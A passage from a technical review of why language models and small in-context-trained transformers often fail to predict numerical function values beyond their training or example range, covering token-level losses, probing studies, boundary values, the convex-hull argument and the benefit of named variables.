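An older study shows a model going past its largest example. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, examined how GPT-2 Small continues sequences such as 1 2 3. They measured how much higher the model scored 4, which continues the sequence, than 3, which repeats the last number. Early attention heads detect that the numbers form a sequence, later heads attend mainly to the last number, and a feed-forward layer after them contributes most to producing the next one. Disabling that layer cut the score difference by more than 90%.

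The sequences only used numbers up to 12, and "1 2 3 4" is extremely common in pretraining data. The model could therefore have memorized the order of these numbers without being able to continue an unfamiliar function. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes attention heads that map a number to the next one. It also describes a language model that was much more likely to predict numbers larger than those in its prompt than smaller ones, which would push predictions out of the prompt's range rather than keep them within it.

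These circuit studies show that attention to earlier examples doesn't prove that a model is copying their outputs. None of the studies uses a table of decimal x and y values, so they don't show how a language model makes the kind of prediction tested in LIFT.

### Why a near miss can cost as much as a distant one

Language models usually train with cross-entropy loss. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong tokens.

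Suppose the correct answer is 13.5, the text so far is "1", and the next token should be "3". The table compares two models that are both probably wrong.

| Probabilities for the next digit | Likely answer | Cross-entropy for this digit | Expected squared error of this digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for 3, 90% for 4 | 14.5 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| 10% for 3, 90% for 9 | 19.5 | 2.30 | 32.4 |

The loss is the same for both answers, although one is off by 1 and the other by 6. Over all the tokens in a number, the loss can even be lower for the worse answer. If the correct value is 9.00, an answer of 8.00 has one wrong token, while 8.99 has three but is a hundred times closer. *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (2025) gives the example of a prediction of 1.98, which can have a lower loss than a more accurate number because more of its tokens match.

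Cross-entropy can still teach regression. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token is correct, so with enough examples near a query the model can learn the right digits. Song and Bahri showed that networks trained to write numbers with plain cross-entropy can perform regression. They suspect that general language models do worse partly because many lack separate tokens for each digit and because random sampling can produce invalid tokens. The missing information about distance is probably a bigger problem outside the training range, where there are no examples.

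Training with cross-entropy may also explain why some models repeat values while others average them. Yu and colleagues gave three forecasting models a series that switched at random between 0 and 1. Chronos, trained with cross-entropy, predicted 0 or 1. The forecasts of TimesFM, trained with squared error, moved towards the mean. Chronos-Bolt, trained with a loss that favours the median, also predicted values in between. When the switching was regular, all three gave similar forecasts. The models also differ in other ways, but the results are consistent with their losses. They also suggest that models are most likely to repeat values when they are uncertain.

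### Digit strings the examples favour

A model given only outputs from −9 to 9 also has a problem with the format of its answer. In the table for y = 0.9x, every output has one digit before the decimal point. Eleven outputs begin with "1", such as 1.08 and 1.98, and in all of them the next token is the decimal point. To write 13.5, the model must put a 3 after the 1, where these examples have a decimal point. If it follows the examples, it will write something like 1.35, which is within the range of the example outputs.

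Fine-tuning reinforces this pattern because cross-entropy loss falls as the model's probability for a decimal point after the first digit approaches 1. A tokenizer with a single token for "13" doesn't solve the problem, since no training output begins with that token either. In a prompted model, induction heads could have a similar effect by copying the decimal point from earlier rows, so the two explanations overlap.

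This could have affected LIFT. Its training outputs had the same range, and the added noise was so small that a two-digit value was very unlikely. But on the linear function, every correct output beyond x = 11.1 has two digits before the decimal point, so the models had to break a pattern that held throughout their training data.

The format can't be the whole explanation. It allows any value up to 9.99, so it could cause predictions to level off near that limit, but not far below it. Halving all the outputs would test how much the format matters. The training outputs would then run from −4.5 to 4.5, and the correct answer at x = 15 would be 6.75, which needs no extra digit. If the model still didn't go above 4.5, the number of digits could not be the reason.

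### Losses and encodings that take size into account

Several researchers have added numerical distance to the training loss. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes two versions of Number Token Loss. One compares the correct digit with the average of the predicted digits:

NTL-MSE = (1/K) × Σₜ (V(ωₜ) − Σⱼ pₜʲ V(j))²

Here K is the number of numerical tokens, V gives a token's numerical value, ωₜ is the correct token at step t, and pₜʲ is the predicted probability of token j. This version of the loss can be zero even when the model gives the correct digit no probability. For example, if the correct digit is 3 and the model gives 50% each to 2 and 4, the average is 3. The other version uses the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average distance from the correct digit, so the loss in this example is 1. In the form that *DEL* (2026) describes, training adds such a distance term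 to the usual cross-entropy.

A digit-by-digit distance still ignores place value. If the correct answer is 9.00, then 8.00 and 9.01 each have one digit off by 1, although the first error is a hundred times larger. *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* therefore proposes a loss computed over several digits together.

Distance terms can also fail to penalise a wrong choice between another digit and a decimal point. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) calculates its extra term from the probabilities of numerical tokens only, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the model should write the 3 in 13.5 but gives 99% to the decimal point and 1% to the 3. After rescaling, the 3 has a probability of 100%, so the extra term is the same as if the model were certain of the right digit, and only the ordinary cross-entropy penalises the mistake.

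Other researchers change how the model writes numbers. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) uses separate tokens for the sign, exponent and digits, so 72.5 becomes 725 × 10⁻¹. This removes the need to know the smallest and largest output in advance, but not the difficulty at x = 15. With three digits, every output from 1 to 9 in the table has the exponent −2, and smaller ones have −3 or −4. The answer 13.5 is 135 × 10⁻¹, and the exponent −1 never appears in the training data.

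A continuous encoding passes a number's value through a smooth function before it enters the network, instead of representing it with separate symbols. In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions*, Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026) cite such encodings and distance-aware losses as ways to address the weakness of number tokens. They conclude that performance depends on the model, the representation and the task.

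A brief search found no test of these losses or encodings on language models beyond the range of their training outputs. They may not be enough, because a loss only acts on the training data. A model trained only on outputs up to 9 is never penalized for getting 13.5 wrong. Random forests usually train on squared error, which fully accounts for the distance between the prediction and the true value, but they still cannot predict outside their training range. The forecasting models that drifted to the mean also used continuous encodings and numerical losses.

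### Finding the number before the model writes it

If a model generated each digit without computing anything about the whole number in advance, it shouldn't be possible to predict the number's size from the model's internal activity before the first digit. Piskorz and colleagues tested this with probes, which are small networks trained to predict something from another model's internal activity.

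They gave Llama-2-7B, which writes one digit at a time, series of numbers with a comma after the last one, and recorded the activity at that comma in the model's last eight layers. One part of the probe predicted the order of magnitude of the model's answer, and another predicted its value. They trained and tested the probe on about 66,000 artificial series, including sine waves, bell curves and random noise. The narrowest range of values was −1 to 1, and the widest was −10,000 to 10,000.

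The probes identified the order of magnitude more than 90% of the time. The table shows how well they predicted the language model's own answers on series between −1 and 1.

| Method of predicting the model's answer | Mean squared error for its mean answer | Mean squared error for its most probable digits |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| Average of the series | 0.035 | 0.065 |
| Last value in the series | 0.087 | 0.109 |

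Probes could also predict how much the model's answers would vary. The 95% intervals they predicted contained 95% to 96% of its answers. The probes were less accurate on new kinds of data. When probes trained on artificial series predicted the model's answers for real ones, their 90% intervals contained only 68% of those answers.

These results are evidence against the simplest form of the token explanation, in which the size of the number stays undecided until the model writes the decimal point. But they don't prove that the model uses what the probe reads from the activity at the comma. That activity also contains information about the series, so a probe trained on thousands of series could have learned to forecast them itself. Changing the activity and checking whether the written number changes would be a stronger test.

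A number that a model computes before writing anything could also be wrong. It could be 9, for example, when the right answer is 13.5. Most of the artificial series were of types that stay within fixed bounds, so the probes provide little evidence about how a model represents an answer beyond its examples.

### Changing the names and the order

Some changes to a prompt leave the function and all its values the same. *Robustness is Important* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) measured how much such changes affected GPT-4o-mini on a linear function of ten inputs with a little noise. One test renamed the inputs from "X0", "X1" and so on to "First_Variable", "Second_Variable", and a separate test reversed the order of the examples. The model answered directly in both.

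The table shows the percentage change in its mean absolute error over 1,000 queries. The researchers drew the inputs from either an exponential or a normal distribution.

| Change | Inputs | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New names | Exponential | 82% | 40% | 6% |
| New names | Normal | 26% | 28% | 29% |
| Reversed examples | Exponential | 69% | 32% | 2% |
| Reversed examples | Normal | 34% | 26% | 10% |

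The 82% figure comes from the most sensitive setting. The measure doesn't distinguish increases in error from decreases, but the error almost certainly went up. The original error was 0.87, so an 82% increase gives 1.59, the same error as always guessing the mean. An 82% decrease would give 0.16, which would be remarkably accurate for a model with ten examples and ten unknown coefficients.

Liu and colleagues also ran the same prompts twice and found that chance differences between runs could not explain the effects. Telling the model that the examples were in no particular order reduced the effect of reversing them from 69% to 44% with ten examples, but raised it from 2% to 6% with 500. After fine-tuning on 4,000 examples, new names changed the error by about 2%, although switching the data to another text format still changed it by 24% in one case. Removing later decimal places had little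 effect with normal inputs, consistent with the rounding test on Claude.

To look for a cause, the researchers measured attention in Llama-3-8B, an open model. While writing its answer, the model attended more to the first and last examples than to those in the middle. Within each example, it attended more to the first and last variables. When the researchers shuffled the variables, the extra attention stayed on the first and last positions.

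This could explain why order matters, since examples at the edge of the list would influence the answer more. But Llama was much less sensitive to names and order than GPT-4o-mini. With ten examples, new names changed its error by 3% and reversing the examples changed it by 10%. Llama's attention pattern can't account for an 82% change in a different model. The researchers also didn't alter the attention to see whether the predictions would change.

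Writing numbers as tokens doesn't explain any of the effect of changing the names, since every number stayed the same. Copying might explain some of it, because attention heads match text as well as numbers, but nobody has shown this. The new names were as uninformative as the old ones, so this effect is separate from that of meaningful names. Meaningful names can add knowledge from pretraining, as *Variable names provide priors* (2026) argues.

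### What each explanation covers

Copying from the context can't explain the original LIFT result, because the fine-tuned models had no example outputs in their prompts. The token explanation applies to them, because they were trained with cross-entropy on outputs that all had the same format.

For prompted models, by contrast, copying is an obvious possible explanation when the answer closely matches something in the prompt, as with the vibration curves. Writing numbers as tokens could explain at most why the model didn't correct the copy.

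| Observation | Copying from the context | Number tokens and cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned LIFT models stayed in range | No | Possibly |
| Prompted models almost reproduced a vibration curve | Yes | Little |
| Models applied a +1 rule to new sums | Only if they copy rules, not values | No |
| Forecasting models drifted to the mean | Only if they average many matches | No |
| Reversing the examples changed the error | Possibly | No |
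| New variable names changed the error | Possibly, in part | No |
| Predictions for bell curves rarely rose above 1 | No | No |

In Lei and Cooper's linear test, the model followed a line out to x = 10,000, so it wrote numbers that were not in its prompt and had more digits than any example. This means that neither copying nor unfamiliar digit strings always prevents extrapolation, at least when the prompt names the type of function.

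Neither copying from the context nor writing numbers as tokens explains the ceiling near 1 for bell curves, which plausibly comes from pretraining. Neither mechanism would produce a limit that stays in place whatever the examples in the prompt imply. Such a limit would have to come from the training data.

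## Limits set by the data a model was trained on

It is hard to show that a limit comes from a language model's pretraining data, because nobody knows exactly which functions and numbers that data contained. Researchers avoid this problem by training small transformers from scratch on functions they generate themselves. They then know the ranges of the inputs, coefficients and outputs in the training data, so they can test a model just inside and just outside those ranges.

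These models learn in context. Each training sequence contains examples of a different function, in the form x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …. At test time, the model gets examples of an unfamiliar function and a query, and answers directly. A value can therefore be "seen" either in the prompt or in the training data, which serves as the pretraining data. Unlike language models, these transformers take in and produce each number as a single quantity instead of a string of digits, and they train on squared error, so their mistakes can't come from number tokenization.

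### Accurate predictions far from the examples

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer on 32 million linear functions of 20 inputs. They drew the inputs and each function's weights from a standard normal distribution.

Squared error is scaled so that always answering 0 scores 1. Twenty examples determine such a function, so least squares then has no error. The model's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. It can't have simply recalled a similar function from training, because even the best match among the 32 million training functions would have given an error of about 0.2.

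The model also predicted well far from the examples in its prompt. In one test, each of the 20 inputs kept the same sign in every example, while the query almost always had a different combination of signs. With 40 examples the error was 0.004, much lower than that of a nearest-neighbour rule.

Even in the ordinary test, almost every query was outside the convex hull of the examples, so the model was extrapolating by the strict definition. A typical query is about 4.5 units from the origin, but 40 examples typically extend at most about 2.2 units in the same direction.

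In most of their tests of unfamiliar prompts, Garg and colleagues kept the average size of the inputs the same as in training. The exception was a test in which they multiplied either the weights or the inputs by a constant. The table shows the errors with 40 examples.

| Multiplied by | Error when the weights change | Error when the inputs change |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
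| 1 (as in training) | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

Tripling the weights made the error about 46 times larger, and tripling the inputs made it almost 1,000 times larger. Shrinking the inputs to a third also increased the error a lot, even though it moved them closer to the centre of the training data.

### Limits that the prompt does not change

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) tested much larger changes of scale on a simpler problem, f(x) = ax + b with a single input, in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*. They trained more than 30 models, with up to 18 layers, on about 1.3 billion examples per distribution. During training, a, b and x came from the same distribution, which was standard normal in the main experiments.

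A model can learn a linear function in two senses. In the weaker sense, its error is close to zero on functions and inputs from the training distribution. In the stronger sense, it must work out the function's parameters, a and b, from the examples it is given, which would let it predict the output for any x.

Naim and colleagues showed that their models learned in the weaker sense but not the stronger one. They kept the inputs standard normal and drew a and b from normal distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 10. The table gives mean squared errors, leaving out the first two predictions in each sequence.

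| Method | Spread 1 | Spread 2 | Spread 3 | Spread 5 | Spread 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer, 1 head | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 26.9 | 153.2 |
| Transformer, 6 layers, 4 heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 87.9 |
| Transformer, 12 layers, 8 heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
| Transformer, 18 layers, 8 heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 64.6 |
| Average of three nearest neighbours | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 4.01 |
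| Always answering 0 | 2.19 | 7.05 | 19.22 | 52.23 | 199.31 |

Some increase in error is inevitable, because functions ten times as large produce squared errors a hundred times as large. The nearest-neighbour rule's error grew at roughly this rate, staying between 1% and 2% of the error from always answering 0. The 12-layer model's error rose from almost 0% to 37% of that baseline.

The inputs did not change in this test, so most queries lay between example inputs. The models therefore failed at interpolation, and averaging three outputs from the prompt would have been much more accurate. Copying from the context can't explain these errors, because a model that copied would have done better.

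Plots of individual functions show that when the correct output was too large, the models' predictions levelled off at what Naim and colleagues call a boundary value, even though the prompt contained larger outputs. Further out, the predictions became erratic but stayed between the upper and lower boundary values. For f(x) = 10x, these values were about −13.7 and 13.7 for the 12-layer model and about −12 and 12 for the 6-layer model.

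The boundary values explain only part of the error. With a spread of 10, about 29% of correct outputs are beyond ±13.7. A model that gave the correct output within those limits and the nearer limit beyond them would have a squared error of about 41. The 12-layer model's actual error was 73.5, so it must also have made substantial mistakes on outputs it was able to produce.

### Where the limits come from

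A normal distribution has no largest value, so Naim and colleagues also trained models with a, b and x spread evenly between −5 and 5. The largest possible value of ax + b is 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. On f(x) = 9x, the largest of these models was fairly accurate up to outputs of about 30, where it levelled off, with a matching limit near −30. Other training ranges produced other limits. This is good evidence that the training data determined the limits, because the architecture stayed the same.

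Naim and colleagues conjecture that the models memorise the largest and smallest values from training. This fits the models trained on evenly spread values but not those trained on normal distributions. Among 1.3 billion outputs of ax + b with standard normal a, b and x, the largest should be about 19, and several hundred should be beyond ±13.7. The 12-layer and 6-layer models levelled off at different values, both well below 19. The limit therefore seems to depend on the range over which the model learned to predict accurately, and very rare training values seem to make little difference.

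In *Two in context learning tasks with complex functions* (2025), Naim and Asher looked for the part of the network responsible for these limits. They removed the feed-forward layers, then the normalisation, then the connections that carry information past each layer, and the limits remained even when only attention was left. Models with a simpler, linear form of attention had them too, so the step that makes attention weights add up to 1 can't be the only cause. They conclude that the limits are intrinsic to attention and follow from training. Their experiments show that attention alone is enough to produce a limit, but not how.

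### Range and precision

Training on larger numbers moves the limits outwards but makes predictions for small numbers less precise. Naim and Asher trained models on linear functions with four ranges of a, b and x. They then tested the models with x between −1 and 1, and a and b in increasingly wide ranges. The table gives the squared errors.

| Training range | Largest possible training output | Test a, b from −1 to 1 | Test a, b from −5 to 5 | Test a, b from −10 to 10 |
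|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 2 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 27.85 |
| −5 to 5 | 30 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| −10 to 10 | 110 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| −100 to 100 | 10,100 | 2,218 | 2,472 | 2,093 |

The authors call this a dilemma, because good results require a narrow training range, which prevents generalisation. But the models with wider ranges are about equally precise relative to the numbers they trained on. For the three wider ranges, the errors in the first test column are 0.013%, 0.011% and 0.020% of the variance of the training outputs. An error of 2,218 is enormous for a function that never exceeds 2, but small for a model trained on outputs in the thousands. Training with squared error does little to make a model accurate on small numbers when its data also contain very large ones.

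Rescaling would avoid much of the problem for linear functions. Dividing every output in the prompt by 10 turns the test with a spread of 10 into the test with a spread of 1, where the 12-layer model's error rounds to 0.0. Multiplying the model's answer by 10 would then give a squared error of at most about 5 instead of 73.5. This requires knowing the training range, which is possible for these models but not for most language models.

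A model can also be inaccurate when the correct output is within the range it can produce. In the last test, no correct output was larger than 20, and the model trained on −5 to 5 could produce values up to about 30, but its error still rose from 0.03 to 1.61. Many of the coefficients were larger than any in its training data, so the range of the coefficients seems to matter as well as the range of the outputs.

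### How both results can be right

Garg and colleagues and Naim and colleagues both used transformers of the same size, with 12 layers and 8 heads, but reached nearly opposite conclusions, mostly because they changed different things. Garg and colleagues mainly changed how the inputs were arranged and whether the outputs were noisy, and scaled the functions by at most 3. Naim and colleagues scaled them by up to 10.

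Where the tests overlap, the results are similar. On functions three times as large as those in training, the error of Naim and colleagues' 12-layer model was 1.6% of the error from always answering 0, and the error of Garg and colleagues' model was at most about 3% of it. Both models had begun to get worse, and only Naim and colleagues tested beyond this point.

"Extrapolation" can mean that a query is outside the range of the examples in the prompt, or that the whole problem is outside the range of the training data. Garg and colleagues' model handled the first case very well because nearly every training sequence required it. Boundary values appear in the second case, even when the query is between two examples.

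Researchers still disagree about what the models learned. Garg and colleagues say their model learned linear regression "to some generality", whereas Naim and colleagues argue that no model using linear regression would have boundary values. That is true of an exact implementation, but a model that only approximates linear regression could have them. The polynomial x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 closely matches the sine of x near zero, but at x = 10 it gives about 677, while the sine is about −0.54. A network could similarly approximate least squares well over its training range and fail badly outside it.

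### Unfamiliar kinds of function

A function can also be unfamiliar to a model even when all its values are ordinary in size. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on mixtures of function types. One mixture combined linear functions that used all 20 inputs with linear functions that used only two. The model trained on an even mixture of these did about as well on each type as a model trained on that type alone, so it could identify the type from the examples. A model trained on only one type did badly on the other, although both are linear.

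A model trained on a mix of straight lines and cosine waves, all functions of one input, again predicted either type well. When given a weighted sum of a line and a wave, it did reasonably well if one part dominated, but its predictions were erratic if both parts mattered. The sums did not require especially large outputs. The limit was the kind of function, so widening the range of the training values would not have removed it.

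The same study shows that this limit can be gradual. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and about 100 or fewer in a billion training functions would have had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5. The model predicted waves well at somewhat uncommon frequencies but failed as the frequencies became extremely rare.

Naim and Asher report that a model trained on polynomials of degree 1, 3 and 5 also predicted those of degree 2 and 4 well. This looks like the opposite result, but the polynomials of degree 2 and 4 weren't entirely new to the model. A cubic with a very small x³ term is almost a quadratic, and random coefficients will sometimes produce one. By contrast, a sum of a line and a wave is not close to any line or wave unless one part is small.

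Shinto, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *To What Extent Can In-Context Learning Solve Unseen Tasks?*, trained a model on arithmetic problems of the form z = ax + by, where each pair of values for a and b defines a task. The model did not extrapolate to untrained tasks, but it could solve tasks it had partly learned. Training on a greater variety of tasks improved its in-context learning. The model's internal activity also differed between unseen and familiar tasks, even though it could not solve the unseen ones.

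It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. Vacareanu and colleagues found that language models predicted the sum of a straight line and a wave better than most conventional methods did, although Yadlowsky and colleagues' model failed on this kind of sum. Pretraining text contains numbers of every size and descriptions of many kinds of function, so a language model may have no single boundary value. In Lei and Cooper's test, the predictions followed a line out to x = 10,000.

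Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to bring their experiment closer to language modelling by dividing the outputs into ranges, treating each range as a token and training with cross-entropy. The model barely learned, so they could not test whether it had the same limits.

LIFT's predictions also stayed within the range of its training data, but its prompts contained no examples. Boundary values are more surprising because they persist even when the prompt contains larger outputs.

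### The convex-hull argument

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, make a much broader claim about language models. They argue that a model cannot reliably perform a task if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The task requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data.
- It requires causal reasoning that the correlations learned in training do not contain.
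- It depends on information from after the latest date in the training data.

Some researchers argue that a language model learns only the probabilities of tokens in its training text, so it can recombine what is in that text but has no basis for going beyond it. They think more data, larger models and better prompts cannot remove this limit, but connecting the model to a physical simulator could.

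GPT-5.2 was tested on an electrical experiment involving a short circuit with diodes that limit the voltage. In the main test, the model wrote a program to generate the measurements, and in a parallel test it wrote the numbers directly. One version of the prompt gave only the circuit's basic ratings, and another described the full procedure. The table shows averages for the 2.5-volt supply in the main test.

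| Source of the data | Voltage | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Real experiment | 0.913 V | 8.46 A |
| GPT-5.2, basic ratings only | 2.501 V | 50.01 A |
| GPT-5.2, full procedure | 0.054 V | 4.89 A |

The first version was hardly a fair test, because the prompt did not mention the diodes. The second is better evidence of a real failure, because even with the full procedure, the voltage was too low by a factor of 17 and the simulated noise was unlike a real sensor's.

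It is much less clear that the convex hull explains this failure. Kimuya and colleagues did not calculate a hull, and could not have, because GPT-5.2's pretraining data are not public. They say the experiment is outside the hull because the training text probably doesn't describe this exact combination of parts, but a combination that is missing from the training data can still lie inside the data's convex hull.

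Even with the training data available, whether a point counts as interpolation would depend on how the data were represented. Take the points (1, 1) and (3, 9) on y = x². Their convex hull is the straight segment between them, which passes through (2, 5), so the correct point (2, 4) is outside it. If we take the logarithms of both coordinates, the curve becomes a straight line and the same point is inside the hull. Kimuya and colleagues suggest using token embeddings or other features but do not choose any.

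The number of dimensions in a model's internal representations causes another problem. Kimuya and colleagues say it is typically 512 to 8,192. By the theorem that Balestriero and colleagues cite, a new point in 512 dimensions is unlikely to fall inside the hull of fewer than about 10⁷⁴ evenly spread points. Real text is not spread evenly, so the figure is only illustrative, but almost any new prompt could fall outside the hull. The condition would then apply to the many tasks that models do well, not only to those they fail.

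Garg and colleagues' model shows that a model can be accurate outside the convex hull of its training data. Its training distribution is known, so the distances can be estimated. A prompt with 40 examples contains 800 input values, which puts it about 28 units from the origin in an 800-dimensional space. Among 32 million training prompts, the furthest in that direction would extend only about 5.5 units. Ordinary test prompts are therefore far outside the hull, yet the model's error on them was 0.0006. When the inputs were multiplied by 3, the error was 0.58. Those prompts are also outside the hull, so what distinguishes the failure from the success is the size of the inputs.

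The hull argument works better in one dimension. For models trained on outputs from −30 to 30, the hull of the outputs is that interval, and the predictions leveled off near −30 and 30.

Some of the experimental evidence is also weak. In the generated data, resistance equalled voltage divided by current to about 17 decimal places, whereas the real data showed differences of about 0.006 ohms. Kimuya and colleagues find this striking because, they argue, independent measurement noise makes perfect agreement impossible. But they also say that the resistance is calculated from the measured voltage and current. Dividing the same two noisy numbers twice gives the same answer, so the agreement is not evidence about whether their noise was independent. The difference in the real data more likely comes from rounding or from how the equipment recorded the values.

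Another result goes against the theory. Kimuya and colleagues place ordinary Ohm's law inside the hull, as material the model should know, so they expected reasonable data at low voltages, where the diodes hardly matter. With the full procedure, all the model's data were in this region, but the current tended to fall as the voltage rose, when in a simple resistor it should rise too.

The definition also leaves out what a prompt can add. A prompt can contain the outputs of a newly invented function, and many of the language models described earlier predicted such functions well. This contradicts the claim by Kimuya and colleagues that a model cannot incorporate information from outside its training data.

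### Extrapolation from training priors

Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) argue in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* that language models extrapolate, in the mathematical sense of the word. In their account, training gives a model many "priors", or learned expectations, and the prompt determines which ones it uses. They call this context-directed extrapolation. They limit the claim to text-only models without tools or agents built around them.

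Much of their argument concerns how the prompt directs the model. A base model, trained only to predict text, needs examples. Llama 3 70B, for instance, picked up the +1 pattern that Ye and colleagues studied from two altered sums. A model trained to follow instructions can often do without examples because the instruction plays the same role. Lei and Cooper's experiments fit this well, since naming a family of functions changed the predicted curve while the examples stayed the same.

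Bonial and colleagues also argue that training data limit what the prompt can achieve. They cite work by Niu and colleagues in which models were worse at continuing patterns of random tokens when those tokens were rare in pretraining. They also cite tests in which models did worse on unusual versions of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9. None of this evidence involves regression, and some of it concerns old models, such as a comparison in which Flan-T5 scored about half as well as children at spotting social blunders.

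The idea that a prompt selects among a model's learned priors is more plausible than the hull argument, because it allows a model to go beyond its data and explains why the wording of a prompt matters. But it makes few firm predictions about numerical functions. A strong prior for lines would explain why a model follows a line to x = 10,000, while a weak prior, or a prompt that selected the wrong one, would explain why it stops following the line at x = 9. The idea fits either result unless someone measures the prior separately.

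Bonial and colleagues offer two predictions and a result that would count against them. The first is that results will vary widely when the relevant priors are weak. Testing this again requires a way to measure the priors. The second is that changing a prompt's form while keeping its meaning will affect results more than keeping its form while disrupting the cue that selects the prior. As worded, this seems backwards, because their account gives that cue the central role. New variable names considerably changed GPT-4o-mini's regression errors, but nobody has compared the two kinds of change on the same numerical task.

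A model's success on a new kind of problem would count against the account if the prompt ruled out help from training. This is hard to ensure when the model's pretraining data are unknown. The paper also acknowledges that, for base models alone, its account is indistinguishable from the view that models merely produce likely continuations of text. It argues for a difference using instruction-tuned models, whose additional training is often undisclosed as well.

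Researchers can test this idea when they know what is in the training data. Yadlowsky and colleagues knew how often each frequency appeared in training, and their model failed on frequencies that were extremely rare. A similar test on a language model would need public pretraining text, such as that of Pythia, the family of open models that Niu and colleagues used. Researchers could count how often different functions and sizes of number appear in the text and check whether those counts predict where the model stops following a trend.

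## What helps: named variables, explicit formulas and fitted code

Naming the quantities can help a language model predict beyond its examples, because the model can then draw on what it learned about them in pretraining. It can also help if the model proposes a formula and uses a fitting routine to find the constants, or writes and runs a program that makes the prediction.

### Naming the quantities

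Suppose a cannonball's height is x − 0.01x² metres when it has travelled x metres, and the examples stop at x = 5. The examples lie almost exactly on a straight line, which predicts a height of 95 metres at x = 100, where the ball actually lands. Someone who knew that the numbers described a cannonball would have fitted a parabola.

Siddiqui, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating LLMs’ Capabilities as Functional Approximators*, use a cannonball to illustrate the two things a good prediction needs. They express this with Bayes' rule:

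p(f | D) ∝ p(D | f) × p(f)

Here f is a possible function and D is the set of examples. The first factor on the right measures how well the function fits the examples, and the second measures how plausible the function was before seeing them. The line and the parabola fit about equally well, so which is more probable depends mainly on the second factor.

To test how well GPT-4 finds patterns in numbers without context, the researchers gave it 25 points from each of ten one-variable functions. A small neural network trained on the same points had a lower error on eight of the ten. On a quadratic, the mean squared error was 0.52 for GPT-4 and 0.03 for the network. The researchers write that GPT-4 struggled with periodic functions, but the network also struggled, with slightly higher errors than GPT-4 on the two periodic functions tested.

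Context made a large difference in a classification task. GPT-4 predicted whether people in the US had a high income from 13 facts about each person, with 100 labelled examples in the prompt. Its accuracy was 62.6% when the facts were unnamed numbers from 0 to 1, and 79.4% when the prompt described them in words and told GPT-4 to use its knowledge of the subject. The second prompt changed several things at once, so we can't attribute the improvement to the names alone. The neural network reached 73.9% with the same 100 examples and 82.0% with 10,000.

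Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, isolated the effect of names more cleanly, and on regression. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B predict insurance costs, used car prices and Indian students' chances of admission to graduate programmes. Each prompt contained 10, 30 or 100 examples with one to three inputs, and the models answered directly. The examples came in three versions:

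- The real names and the real outputs.
- Anonymous names, such as "Feature 1" and "Output", and the real outputs.
- The real names and random outputs.

Random outputs in the examples gave the worst predictions, and adding more of these examples made the predictions worse. A model that relied only on prior knowledge of insurance would not have been affected, so the models were clearly learning from the examples, but they also used the variable names. With 10 examples, real names gave much lower errors than anonymous ones, and generally lower errors than a random forest or ridge regression (a version of least squares that keeps the coefficients small). By 100 examples, the advantage had mostly gone. Replacing the names with unrelated ones, such as "Married" for "Smoker Status", was no better than anonymising them.

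Naming the variables made almost no difference to the predictions for Indian students. Nafar and colleagues think the models had seen less about this subject in pretraining, which would fit their account. But the three inputs were also strongly correlated, which left less for prior knowledge to add.

The queries came from the same datasets as the examples, so the experiment was not designed to test extrapolation. But with only 10 examples, many queries fall outside the examples' range. If the three inputs were independent and continuous, about 45% of queries would fall outside that range on at least one input, compared with 6% for 100 examples. Part of the benefit of names may therefore come from extrapolation, but the published errors don't separate queries outside the range from those inside it.

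Errors also rose when Nafar and colleagues sorted the anonymous examples by output, especially with 100 examples. Predictions were higher on average after an ascending list and lower after a descending one. The models may have been partly continuing the list of outputs instead of using the inputs. When a function is rising and its examples are in order, continuing the list could be mistaken for extrapolation.

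### When recall looks like extrapolation

Nafar and colleagues mention world population as a case where a model could rely on facts from its training data. If the examples stop in 1990 and the query is 2020, an answer of 7.8 billion would be correct, but the model might have recalled the figure instead of extrapolating from the examples. The same model could fail on a quantity whose later values were not in its training data.

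Recalling a rule is different. A model that knows projectiles follow parabolas can use this for a cannonball nobody has fired before. Several checks help to tell whether a model is recalling values, applying a known rule or following the examples:

- Ask the named question without any examples. If the answer is just as accurate, the examples contributed little.
- Keep the examples and remove the names. If the model now fails only beyond the examples, the names were probably supplying the trend.
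- Make the examples disagree with the real figures. If every population figure is 20% lower, a model that follows the examples should answer about 6.2 billion for 2020, while one that recalls the figure will still answer 7.8 billion.
- Give the model a few consecutive rows from the published dataset and ask for the next. An exact continuation of unpredictable values shows that it memorised at least part of the file. A failure proves little, since it may remember the values without their order.
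- Use measurements made after the model's training data ends.

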